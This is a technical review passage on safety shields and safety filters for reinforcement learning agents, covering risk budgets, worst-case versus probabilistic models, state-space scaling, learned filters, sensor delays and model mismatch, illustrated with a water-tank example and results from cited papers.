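Two recent designs limit the total by keeping track of the risk that the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to each state, which serves as a risk budget. The budget is the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still incur. It begins at the permitted total p. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to each possible next state, under two conditions:

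- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below its own minimal risk, the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from there.

An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget is always 1. If the agent reached unsafe states with a probability above p, their budgets alone would push the average budget above p. The first condition rules that out, so the total risk stays within p whatever the agent learns.

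In the chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the bad state uses up 0.1 × 1, the entire budget, and the next state receives 0. From then on, the agent can only take A. If it takes A first, it keeps the 0.1 for later. It may also choose at random between A and B, which uses only part of the budget.

The second condition requires careful computation because the usual algorithm approaches the minimal risk from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, a variant that also gives an upper bound.

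They tested the method in six simulated environments with between 81 and more than 100,000 states and permitted totals between 0.001 and 0.05. Four were grids in which the agent's moves went astray with a probability of 0.1 or 0.04. Another was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost. The sixth, a buffer for 20 data packets, was the most like the tank. Packets left at random while the agent refilled the buffer quickly or slowly, and the unsafe event was using the fast setting too often.

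The shielded agent stayed within the permitted risk throughout training in all six environments. It also earned clearly more reward than two standard methods that build a cost constraint into the learning. The budgets slowed learning because they enlarge the set of states and actions. The delay was slight in most environments but considerable in two grids where the agent had to cross or avoid lava, since the safe route there is much harder to find than the direct one. Training took no more than 100,000 steps in any environment.

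*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both be safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a threshold of zero, a shield can do both.

The proof uses a small example. A random event sends the system to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, the agent can take a harmless action or one that certainly leads to harm, and the total probability of harm must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the two states meets this limit exactly, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to cause harm and so exceeds the limit. The limit applies across all the courses that events could take, but a shield observes only one of them. When the agent proposes the harmful action in one state, the shield therefore cannot observe what the agent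 would have done in the other. If it blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe policy, and if it allows the action in both states, it may be letting an unsafe policy through.

The paper's solution is to decide in advance which risks to allow. A program starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds riskier ones from a log of the agent's behaviour. Before each addition, it computes the total risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit, and it rejects the addition if that risk is above the limit. An online version does the same while the agent is running, but it blocks a new risky choice at first and can allow it only from the next episode onwards. If it could allow such choices immediately, then in the example with two states it would allow the harmful action in whichever state occurred, and the total risk would be 1.

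In tests on four models, the constructed shields kept to every threshold, unlike the common probabilistic shield described earlier. They needed up to about 430 megabytes of memory, compared with about 10 for a shield that permits only the safest actions. The online version handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, which would be fast enough for most industrial processes. Its reliance on episodes is a more serious obstacle, because its decisions take longer as an episode grows and a waterworks that runs without interruption has no obvious time for an update.

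Both designs assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and the bound is invalid if those probabilities are estimated wrongly. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) drops this assumption. Its shield also uses a risk budget, but a neural network learns from experience to estimate the cost of each action. The resulting bound limits only the expected cost, so an individual run can still have a high cost. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates, which somebody would have to establish separately in a plant. The paper's proof that the shield does not rule out the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

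### What a worst-case model costs

A defender of worst-case models could reply that these methods are unnecessary, because a worst-case model already includes every random outcome, needs no probabilities that might be wrong, and gives a guarantee that does not weaken over time. The tank with irregular demand supports this reply, since absolute safety there meant giving up only one litre.

In other environments, ruling out all risk lowers the reward more. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package on a grid with buildings, where each cell had its own wind direction and the wind had a 5 per cent probability of displacing the drone. They used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The agent without a shield learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow passage with a relatively high risk of collision. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the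 agent flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, which rules out any risk just as a worst-case model does, it flew around the buildings and earned a lower reward.

Lower risk thresholds led to fewer collisions, as expected. The agents allowed a small risk also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The simulated wind followed the probabilities that the shield assumed, so the experiment shows how caution affects learning and reward but does not test the shield's model of the wind.

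The table uses figures from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* to show the share of actions that two shields permitted to an agent trained without regard to safety. One shield kept the risk at zero, and the other, built from a log, could accept a total risk of up to 0.2.

| Model | Actions allowed at zero risk | Actions allowed with a limit of 0.2 | Risk with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
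| Slippery corridor | 2.0% | 96.8% | 0.125 |
| Power management | 77.1% | 90.8% | 0.097 |
| Smaller drone delivery | 20.7% | 65.6% | 0.200 |
| Larger drone delivery | 16.0% | 74.3% | 0.200 |

The differences are large, but few operators would accept a 20 per cent risk of a serious accident. With the strictest limit tested for each model (0.05 for the corridor and 0.01 for the others), the gain for the same agent shrank to about two percentage points or less. A more cautious agent gained much more in the smaller drone model, where the share of allowed actions rose from 55.4 to 83.0 per cent at a limit of 0.01. The loss from insisting on zero risk depends on the process and the agent, so a plant would have to measure it. The share of allowed actions is only a rough guide to performance, because blocking one action can matter more than blocking a hundred others.

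Cano Córdoba tried a worst-case model in a more realistic setting, the driving simulator CARLA. The shield had to prevent collisions with another car at a junction and with pedestrians at a crossing. Its model only approximated CARLA's continuous vehicle dynamics, using distances in steps of 2 metres, speeds in steps of 1 metre per second and a decision every half second. To allow for the difference, he made the model pessimistic by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. He also made CARLA's standard driver more reckless so that the shield would need to intervene.

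The shield prevented every collision in the scenarios Cano Córdoba tested. Because the simulator and the shield model used different equations, this is better evidence than a collision-free record in a grid world from which the shield itself was computed. Two observations weaken it. In the pedestrian tests, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, which Cano Córdoba attributes to the model's coarse steps. No violation followed, but the guarantee did not cover those moments. The shield also switched on and off repeatedly during a single approach to the junction, because it guarded against manoeuvres that the other car never made.

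Cano Córdoba concludes that his model reflected reality "most of the time" and was good enough for these experiments, but that each new application would need laborious tuning. He doubts whether shields of this kind are viable, given how much their caution can reduce performance and users' trust. For a later project, a car that parks itself, he chose a probabilistic shield to make emergency braking less intrusive. The shield's model draws pedestrians' walking speeds from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so a worst-case version would have needed an arbitrary cut-off.

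The argument for worst-case models therefore holds where physics sets the limit. A pump cannot deliver more than its motor and pipes permit, and if that maximum leaves enough room to operate, an engineer has little reason to use probabilities. The argument fails for stuck valves, faulty gauges and human behaviour. Modelling every possible outcome of these can empty the winning region, and an engineer who excludes some outcomes as too unlikely has accepted a risk without calculating it. A model can instead use fixed ranges for the flows and probabilities for the faults. Its guarantee is then no longer absolute, and the operator needs to know the total risk over a stated period of operation, which the threshold for a single action does not give.

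## Why many state variables make shields hard to compute

A program that computes a worst-case or probabilistic shield has to visit every state of the model. A basic tank has 101 levels, so a waterworks with n such tanks has 101ⁿ states, one for every combination of levels.

| Tanks | Joint states | Memory at one bit per state | One pass at a billion states per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 13 bytes | 0.1 microseconds |
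| 2 | 10,201 | 1.3 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 5 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 gigabytes | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 1.10 × 10²⁰ | 14 million terabytes | 3,500 years |

A probabilistic shield needs more memory because it stores a risk for each state instead of a single bit. Better hardware helps little, since a thousand times the speed and memory would allow only one more tank.

The largest discrete models in the tests described so far had around 100,000 states, which is more than a model of two tanks has and fewer than a model of three. Exact programs can handle billions of states in favourable cases, so a model of five tanks is close to the limit and a model of ten is far beyond it.

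Variables such as temperature and speed are continuous, so engineers first lay a grid over their possible values. Let g(s) be the safety margin of state s, meaning its distance from the nearest forbidden state, with a negative sign if s is itself forbidden. The program then solves

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w)) },

where f gives the next state after action a and disturbance w. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The winning region consists of the states where V is not negative. Engineers call this method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and they solve the equation by dynamic programming, which updates every grid point repeatedly until the values settle.

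*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of this approach at six continuous dimensions. With 50 grid points per variable, six variables give about 16 billion points, and a seventh raises the number to about 780 billion. A single distillation column can have more than six variables.

### Separate shields for tanks that share a supply

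Engineers could try to avoid modelling every combination of tank states by giving each tank its own shield. Two models with 101 states each are much easier to handle than one with 10,201. This works if the tanks are independent, but tanks in a waterworks usually share pumps and pipes.

Suppose two basic tanks share a supply that can fill only one at a time. The tank being filled gains 1 litre per step and the other loses 1. When both tanks hold 1 litre, each separate shield allows its valve to close, because a level of 0 is permitted. If both close, both tanks reach 0. Each shield then requires its valve to be open, but the supply can fill only one tank, so the other runs dry.

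The first pass of a search over the joint states marks the state with both tanks at 0 as dangerous. The agent can fill the first tank, the second or neither, and each choice takes at least one level below 0. The next pass finds no other dangerous states. The joint shield therefore needs one rule that the separate shields lack, which forbids closing both valves when both tanks hold 1 litre.

The separate shields are wrong about only one joint state in 10,201, so a test from random starting levels could easily miss it. An agent rewarded for saving energy would still probably reach it, because keeping both valves closed for as long as the shields allow increases its reward.

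The separate shields fail when a third tank shares the supply. The three tanks together lose 3 litres to demand at each step and the supply delivers at most 2, so the total falls by at least 1 litre per step and some tank must eventually run dry. The joint winning region is therefore empty, but each separate shield still classifies every level from 0 to 100 as safe.

The separate shields are unsafe because, in their models, opening a valve always raises the level by 1 litre. In the plant, the level falls by 1 litre if the supply is busy elsewhere. An engineer could add this outcome to each model, but a worst-case search would then treat the supply as always busy. It would mark 0 litres as dangerous, then 1 litre, and so on up to 100, which would make the shields useless.

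A fixed timetable solves the problem for two tanks. If only the first tank can use the supply on even steps and only the second on odd steps, each shield can rely on the supply being available on its tank's turns. Each shield's model tracks its tank's level and whose turn it is, which takes 202 states. The shield lets the tank skip a turn only if the tank holds at least 2 litres, because it will lose 1 litre in that step and another in the next. If a larger supply could sustain ten tanks in rotation, each tank's model would have 1,010 states, for a total of 10,100 instead of 10²⁰.

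Shields that divide the system in this way are called factored shields. The timetable makes them safe, but it also rules out many safe ways of running the plant. If the first tank is full on its turn, the supply goes unused even when the second is nearly empty. Engineers can also arrange the parts in a hierarchy, as in a microgrid test described in a later section. In either case, someone has to find constraints on how the parts interact that hold in the plant and leave each part enough freedom to operate.

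### Leaving variables out

Engineers can also shrink the model by leaving variables out. Removing water temperature from the earlier tank model reduces it from 101,000 states to 10,100, and no relevant information is lost if temperature does not affect the level.

Removing the supply pressure, however, leaves either no shield or an unsafe one. Suppose the supply sometimes fails for up to five steps and then works for at least five. A model that tracks these outages has roughly ten times as many states as the basic one, but it yields a reasonable shield, which holds 5 litres in reserve whenever an outage could begin. A model without this information must allow for a failure at every step, and therefore for an outage that never ends, so its winning region is empty. The engineer could assume a constant supply instead, but then the first outage could empty the tank.

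Such simplifications can be tested in practice on robots. In *Shield-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026) compared several shields for a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid stepping on objects such as phones, packages and cables. Two of the shields modelled the robot as a unicycle, a common simplification that keeps only its position, direction and speed. One used Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and the other used a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe set.

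Both substantially reduced the number of unsafe planned steps compared with no shield. However, the robot touched obstacles more often with them than with a shield that simulated its whole body. Any guarantee from the simplified model applies only to the unicycle, which has no feet, so it doesn't rule out the robot stepping on a cable.

### Computing only what lies ahead

Ten tanks can reach only a small fraction of their 10²⁰ joint states within a few steps. If each tank has its own supply, its level changes by exactly 1 litre per step, so after three steps it can have only four values. The ten tanks together can then be in 4¹⁰ states, about a million. An online shield therefore examines only the states reachable within a short horizon, while the system runs. Thumm and Althoff's shield for the robot arm worked in a similar way.

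The saving disappears as the horizon grows. After ten steps, the ten tanks could be in 11¹⁰ states, or about 26 billion. But a shield with too short a horizon misses a violation until it is too late to prevent it. The worn valve, for example, causes an overflow three steps after it opens at 98 litres. A shield with a two-step horizon finds no violation and allows the valve to open, and one step later it can no longer prevent the overflow.

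Online shields also have to finish their calculations in time. Shirwatkar and colleagues' shield predicts the next five footsteps with a full physics simulation. If it predicts a collision, it tries hundreds of alternative footholds and improves the best ones in several rounds while the robot keeps walking.

With one version of the search, increasing the number of rounds from three to six lengthened the calculation from about 0.26 to 0.64 seconds. The average number of time steps in which the robot touched an obstacle rose from 28.6 to 45.8, because the plans were out of date by the time they were ready. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe that this trade-off between searching longer and acting on current information is fundamental to shields that plan while the robot moves. A half-second calculation is fast enough for a water tank, which changes slowly, but it may be too slow for a pressure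 surge.

### Backup policies and predicted recovery

A short look-ahead is enough if it ends in a state from which a backup policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves while the backup policy is in control. Before allowing an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup policy then took over. If the system would reach the invariant set without a violation, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over, which is safe because the shield confirmed at the previous step that this policy could bring the system to the invariant set without a violation.

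This method, called model predictive shielding, avoids searching through all states. In a deterministic system, one simulated run per decision is enough. In a stochastic system, the shield needs many runs per decision to establish that failure is rare. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 runs per decision, all without a failure.

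Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replace these runs with a direct calculation. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that fits a function to data and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, which is larger where data are scarce. Their shield uses it to learn how the system behaves from the agent's own experience, and checks each action as follows:

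1. It predicts the next state and its uncertainty, which gives an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) intended to contain the true state with a chosen probability.
2. It repeats the prediction for up to N steps under the backup policy, and carries the uncertainty forward.
3. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states and the last one lies within the invariant set.

The shield does not require the system's equations in advance, but the engineer must supply a backup policy and its invariant set. The backup policy is a linear controller that pushes the system back towards a resting point with a force proportional to the system's distance from that point.

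The guarantee is probabilistic. If the shield accepts a risk of εₜ at step t, the total risk is at most the sum of εₜ over all steps. If the accepted risk is 0.0001 per step, the probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is at least 0.9. At one decision per second, this lower bound would fall to zero in less than three hours.

Goodall and Belardinelli note that the risk accepted at each step can shrink over time so that the sum stays small forever. But with their suggested formula and a total of 0.01, the risk accepted per step after a year of one-second steps would be around 10⁻¹⁸. That is almost nine standard deviations out on a normal distribution, and no plant has enough data to confirm that its errors follow the distribution that far out.

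The full version of their paper (2026) reports tests on nine simulated tasks with two to four state variables. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, steering around obstacles and keeping to a speed limit. All nine had small random disturbances and measurement noise. At the end of training, the estimated probability of staying safe was 1.000 in every task, averaged over five runs. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data.

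Goodall and Belardinelli also tested two earlier versions of model predictive shielding, which likewise scored 1.000. Both versions assume known, deterministic dynamics, so Goodall and Belardinelli removed the disturbances and noise when testing them. The perfect scores therefore don't show how well these methods handle randomness.

Shielding reduced reward even with four variables. In a version of the cart task that rewarded movement, the shielded agent earned an average reward of 30.7. An agent trained only to keep its expected violations low earned 152, with a safety probability of 0.98. In other tasks, such as the valley, the new shield gave the best result of the methods compared.

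The proof also assumes that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. In the obstacle tasks, every prediction from step 12 to step 20 failed a test for normality. The deviations were small, and with 5,000 samples the test detects even slight ones. Goodall and Belardinelli say their approximate sampling could be partly responsible. But the bound depends on rare events in the tails, where a small deviation can matter most.

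### A robot that stayed safe by standing still

The same paper includes a harder task, Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward without falling. Its state has 11 dimensions, and the agent controls three joints. The robot receives 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

The shielded agent's safety probability was 1.000 and its return was 1,000, with no variation between runs. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup policy kept the robot standing and nothing the agent had learned affected what the robot did.

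The problem came from the invariant set, the region around the robot's resting position in which the backup policy kept it safe. Goodall and Belardinelli built this policy from a linear approximation of the robot's behaviour near that position. To find the largest such region, they repeatedly doubled its size parameter and tested each candidate with 256 simulated runs. The candidates soon began to fail, and the largest region that passed was extremely small compared with the robot's normal range of movement. Almost every state the robot encountered therefore counted as unrecoverable.

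The safety proof is weaker for Hopper than for the nine small tasks. The proof requires an invariant set, which the backup policy never leaves under any permitted disturbance. The experimenters left out disturbances for Hopper because of the problem's complexity, and a few hundred simulated runs cannot prove that a set is invariant.

In Hopper, the agent never acted, yet its return of exactly 1,000 counts as the best among methods with perfect safety, tied with the two older shields. In the table of results, only the intervention rate shows that the agent did nothing. Goodall and Belardinelli report this openly and conclude that finding large enough invariant sets for complex systems remains an open problem.

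The intervention rate can therefore reveal when safety comes entirely from the shield and when the test contained no danger. A violation count also needs a measure of task performance, because a plant that never starts has no violations. Task performance shows whether the agent benefited from the freedom the shield left it. The most informative comparison is with the backup policy running alone. If the shielded agent does no better, the operator could use that simple controller without any learning.

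### Learned safety filters

The Hopper example does not show that shields must become useless in many dimensions. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. Like the shield computed for the tank, such a filter blocks only actions that could lead out of the winning region, so the agent can still carry out the best safe policy. It also replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action, so the agent cannot collect more reward than that policy does. A learning algorithm that would normally find the best policy therefore finds the best safe one when the filter is in place. This agrees with the earlier result that a shield with a risk threshold of zero can leave every safe policy unchanged.

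A perfect filter requires the whole winning region, but nobody can compute that region exactly when there are many state variables. The Hopper shield had only a tiny part of it.

Oh and colleagues approximate the winning region with a neural network. An agent learns in a simulator to keep the safety margin as large as possible, and the network learns to estimate V, the smallest margin the agent can maintain. The agent's policy then becomes the backup. The method scales to many variables because it learns from the states the simulation visits instead of covering a grid. The network's errors have no known limit, and it may classify a dangerous state as safe.

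They tested the approach on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The car receives more than 40 observations. In one task it had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. They used the network in two ways:

- A value-based filter relied directly on the network's estimate. It allowed fewer violations than either of two standard methods without a filter, but not zero.
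- A rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the learned backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car would come to a safe stop. It had no violations in either task over five training runs.

With either filter, final returns were as high as those of the methods without a filter. On the circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and got higher returns than all the others, probably because it wasted less time on crashes.

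This is good evidence against the view that a shield must sacrifice either safety or usefulness when there are many variables. But the task is easier than the number of observations suggests. A car on a flat floor has a position, a direction and a few speeds, and many of its observations only describe where the fixed obstacles are. The rollout-based filter also predicts with a simulator of the same car, so its result has the circularity discussed earlier. Most importantly, a stationary car is safe as long as it stays still. Hopper had no such simple safe state, because a hopping robot has to keep its balance even to stand still.

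### Legged robots and the gap between proof and hardware

Four-legged robots have many more moving parts than a car, and researchers have tested learned or predictive shields on real ones. Shirwatkar and colleagues ran their foothold shield on a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot whose 12 joints would make a grid impossible. The shield remains manageable because it only chooses where the feet should land, while the trained walking policy controls the joints.

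The robot crossed areas with small objects on the floor and walked around larger obstacles, and all the hardware runs succeeded. The violation counts come from simulation, where the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging or when the policy took an extra step, although the planned footholds were safe. The shield received the exact position of every obstacle in advance. Shirwatkar and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

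Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained a filter for the same type of robot to play a game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each player tries to reach the other's end of the field, and the robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter uses 62 observations and 12 action variables. During training, a simulated adversary tried to make the robot fail, which exposed the filter to harder situations than random play would have.

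In simulation, robots trained with this filter won more often than those trained with eight other safe learning methods. Wu and colleagues then tested the robot against a human opponent who used tactics that were not in its training. They prove that perfect filters preserve the best safe strategies when both players take only safe actions. The proof does not cover the learned filter that ran on the robot, and a high win rate does not give a bound on falls and collisions.

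In the simulation study *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a group of networks to predict whether a four-legged robot would fail within a fixed number of steps, and gave more weight to the pessimistic ones. The resulting safety filter reduced failures when the experimenters pushed the robot, disturbed its actions or changed the ground. Networks with longer horizons gave earlier warnings, but they were harder to train and could make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

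As the robot improved, failures became rare in the training data, so Ju and colleagues stored past failures separately and kept training on them. An industrial operator cannot collect examples of burst vessels, so the failures would have to come from a simulator, and the filter would learn to recognize failure as the simulator models it.

| Work | Variables | Setting | Safety result | Proof for the shield that ran |
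|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall and Belardinelli, nine small tasks | 2–4 state variables | Simulation | No violations measured at the end of training, some early on | Probabilistic, under assumptions about the learned model |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, Hopper | 11 state variables | Simulation | No violations, but the shield intervened at every step | Incomplete, because only sampling supports the invariant set |
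| Oh and colleagues, value-based | More than 40 observations | Simulation | Fewer violations | None |
| Oh and colleagues, rollout-based | More than 40 observations | Simulation | No violations | Yes, given an accurate simulator and a safe stop |
| Shirwatkar and colleagues | 12 joints | Simulation and hardware | Fewer violations in simulation | None |
| Wu and colleagues | 62 observations | Simulation and hardware | More games won | None, because the proof assumes a perfect filter |
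| Ju and colleagues | Four-legged robot | Simulation | Fewer failures | None |

None of these systems has both a hardware test and a proof that covers the shield it ran. The robots show that a shield can be useful in a system far too large for an exact search. Claims of no violations are better supported in the smaller or simpler simulations, which have proofs.

Whether an industrial plant can stop safely may therefore matter more than how many variables it has. A conveyor belt, much like the simulated car, can usually stop at any time, so its shield needs to predict only the next few seconds. A waterworks cannot stop, because demand continues and the tanks run dry. A chemical reactor may keep producing heat after its feed closes, so its backup policy has to keep the cooling running. Engineers would have to determine which states that policy works from, accounting for all the variables that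 affect it, even though sensors may measure only some of them.

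## When sensors, delays or changed dynamics break the shield's model

Model mismatch is a safety-relevant difference between the shield's model and the plant. For a worst-case shield, a mismatch exists when an action can take the plant from its current state to one that the model does not include among the possible next states. A wrong water temperature in the tank model is not a mismatch, because temperature does not affect the water level.

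Model mismatch and randomness can each occur without the other. Irregular demand makes the tank stochastic, but its worst-case shield is safe because the model includes both outcomes. The tank with the faster valve is deterministic, but its shield fails because the valve lets in 3 litres per step and the model assumes 2.

A probabilistic shield can also fail when its list of outcomes is complete but the probabilities are wrong. In the model of the worn valve, the probability of a step without demand was 0.05, so an opening at 96 litres had a 0.73 per cent risk of overflow. If the true probability is 0.2, the risk is 10.4 per cent, but a shield with a threshold of 1 per cent still allows the opening because it uses the modelled risk. This error does not affect the worst-case shield.

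### A gauge that is one step late

Suppose the gauge on the basic tank shows each level one step late. The tank is deterministic, and the agent keeps the valve open to fill it.

| True level | Gauge reading | Level the shield predicts after opening | Actual next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 | 101 |

In the last row, the shield allows the valve to open at a reading of 99, and the tank overflows. This happens every time the agent fills the tank in one go.

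While the valve stays open, the late gauge rises by 1 litre per step, as the model predicts, so comparing readings with predictions would not reveal the fault. The two disagree only when the valve changes position or when the delay begins.

An engineer who knows the length of the delay can correct the shield by having it store the last command. The level is now 1 litre above the reading if that command opened the valve, and 1 litre below if it closed the valve. The shield can then use the exact level without giving up any capacity.

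With irregular demand, the stored commands no longer determine the level. After d steps with the valve open, the level is between d and 2d litres above the reading, and one more opening could add another 2 litres, so the shield can allow another opening only if the reading is at most 98 − 2d. With a delay of ten steps, that limit is 78 litres, and the true level could then be anything from 88 to 98 litres. Randomness and delay together reduce usable capacity more than either does alone.

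Cano Córdoba's driving shields allow for late observations in a similar way, but their guarantee holds only up to a fixed maximum delay. If the tank's gauge is two steps late and the shield corrects for only one, the tank still overflows.

### Shields for incomplete observation

A late gauge is a special case of partial observability, where the sensors do not reveal the full state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) computes shields for such systems. The shield tracks every state the system could be in, given past observations and actions. It allows an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some policy could still keep the system safe from every state in the resulting set.

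For example, suppose the tank's gauge is up to date but may be wrong by up to 1 litre. A reading of 99 means that the level is 98, 99 or 100, so a shield that uses only this reading has to forbid opening the valve. But if the previous reading was 97, the level was then between 96 and 98, and opening the valve raised it to between 97 and 99. Only 98 and 99 fit both readings, so the shield can allow another opening.

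The method does not need transition probabilities. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield computed from an incomplete model still avoids every forbidden state if the model contains every transition the real system can make. They write that the same hard guarantee is generally impossible with a weaker requirement on the model. Their theorems also assume that the model describes the sensors correctly. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 2 litres but the model allows for an error of only 1, the shield's set of possible levels may not include the true one.

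In simulated tasks where rewards were rare, only the shielded agents explored safely. Unshielded agents that received the set of possible states as extra information still made unsafe choices, and some unshielded agents did so even after training. The shielded agents often learned faster too.

Tracking every level a tank might be at takes more computation than tracking a single known level. A tank with 101 levels has 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of levels, although only a few of them can arise with a good gauge. Carr and colleagues use a solver for logical formulas to avoid listing them all, but partial observation adds to the difficulty that many state variables already cause.

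### A sudden change in a grid world

Even with perfect sensors, a shield can still fail if the plant changes. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on this problem. It used a version of Frozen Lake, a standard test in which a robot crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one without falling into holes. The grid had 10 × 10 squares, 16 of them holes.

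The shield received the positions of the holes but had to learn how the robot moves. A neural network with 12 hidden neurons predicted the displacement each action would cause, and the shield looked one step ahead. The shield chose the action with the highest expected reward among those predicted to be safe.

After 350 episodes, the experimenters changed the rules so that every move took the robot one square further. They call this phase "slippery", although nothing in it was random. They restored the original rules for the last 150 episodes. They ran 50 trials of 700 episodes each. The paper gives the length of the changed phase both as 150 episodes and as episodes 350 to 550, but only the second figure fits the total of 700.

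The ordinary shield prevented every fall in the first phase. Immediately after the change, it predicted that the robot would stop one square short of where it landed, so it allowed moves that ended in a hole. When a prediction was wrong, the program collected 1,000 new samples and retrained the network, and falls became rarer.

The method that gives the paper its name adds a margin during this period, in four steps:

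1. At each step, the program compares the robot's position with the predicted one.
2. If they differ, it takes the distance between them as the width of a zone around every hole.
3. The shield then blocks any move that it predicts will end in a hole or in this zone.
4. The program removes the zone after 800 consecutive correct predictions.

If a hole lies two squares ahead, the outdated network predicts that the robot will stop on the square before it. That square is within the shield's one-square margin around the hole, so the shield blocks the move even though the prediction is wrong.

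| Agent | Average rate of unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Without a shield | 0.772% |
| With a shield | 0.0156% |
| With a shield and Fear Field | 0.00179% |

The shield reduced the rate by a factor of about 50, and Fear Field reduced it further by a factor of almost 9. These averages include the first 350 episodes, in which the shielded agents never fell, so the rates just after the change were higher. With Fear Field, 60 per cent of the trials had no unsafe states. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the remaining falls to errors in the retrained network.

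In 2 of the 50 trials, the agent never relearned a working policy after the original rules returned. The network had not adapted properly, so the robot kept falling, which prevented the program from gathering the data it needed to correct the network.

The margin also appears only after a wrong prediction. If the rules change while the robot is two squares from a hole and about to move towards it, the robot falls before the program has anything to compare. This is less of a problem for the tank, because a filling run takes many steps. If the supply pressure rises when the tank is half full, the first wrong prediction comes long before the level is near the top, but if it rises at 99 litres, the first wrong prediction comes when the tank overflows.

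Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues point out that their environment was deterministic and that the effect of randomness remains to be studied. Their settings suggest it would be large. If the robot also slipped by chance in 5 per cent of its moves, the probability of 800 correct predictions in a row would be 0.95⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, so the zone would in practice never disappear. A larger tolerance for errors could prevent this, but it would also hide real changes of the same size. In a stochastic plant, a monitor has to compare many readings with a distribution before it can tell a real change from random variation, and the plant keeps running in the meantime.

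### Shields for a range of probabilities

Engineers can also make a shield safe for a range of models before deployment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) does this for probabilistic shields with a risk budget. The method samples each action in each state many times to compute an interval for every transition probability. The shield then checks the budget against the worst probabilities within those intervals.

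For the worn valve, suppose that engineers observe 100 steps and find no demand in 5 of them. The 95 per cent interval for the probability of a step without demand runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent. At the upper end, opening the valve at 96 litres has an overflow risk of 3.5 per cent, so a robust shield with a threshold of 1 per cent blocks it. If they find no demand in 500 of 10,000 steps, the upper end falls to just under 5.5 per cent and the risk to below 0.9 per cent, so the shield can allow the opening. A shield that used the plain estimate of 5 per cent would allow it in both cases, even though 100 steps provide little evidence that it is safe.

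The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence level, which is the probability that all the intervals contain the true values. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shields with shields computed from plain estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. They set the confidence level at 95 per cent and used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

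Every robust shield that the program could construct met the required safety probability. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield satisfied the requirement, as in the slippery version of Pac-Man. Shields based on plain estimates often missed the requirement with small and moderate samples, although their agents earned high rewards. With more samples, the agents with robust shields earned almost as much reward as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

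Each safety figure came from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is enough to reveal a large shortfall but not a small one. The method's proof supports it more strongly than these figures do, but the proof has three conditions that are hard to meet in a plant.

One condition is having samples of every action in every state. Engineers can collect these without risk in a simulator, but in a plant they would have to open the valve at 99 litres thousands of times. If they sample from a simulator instead, the resulting intervals apply to the simulator and may not hold for the plant.

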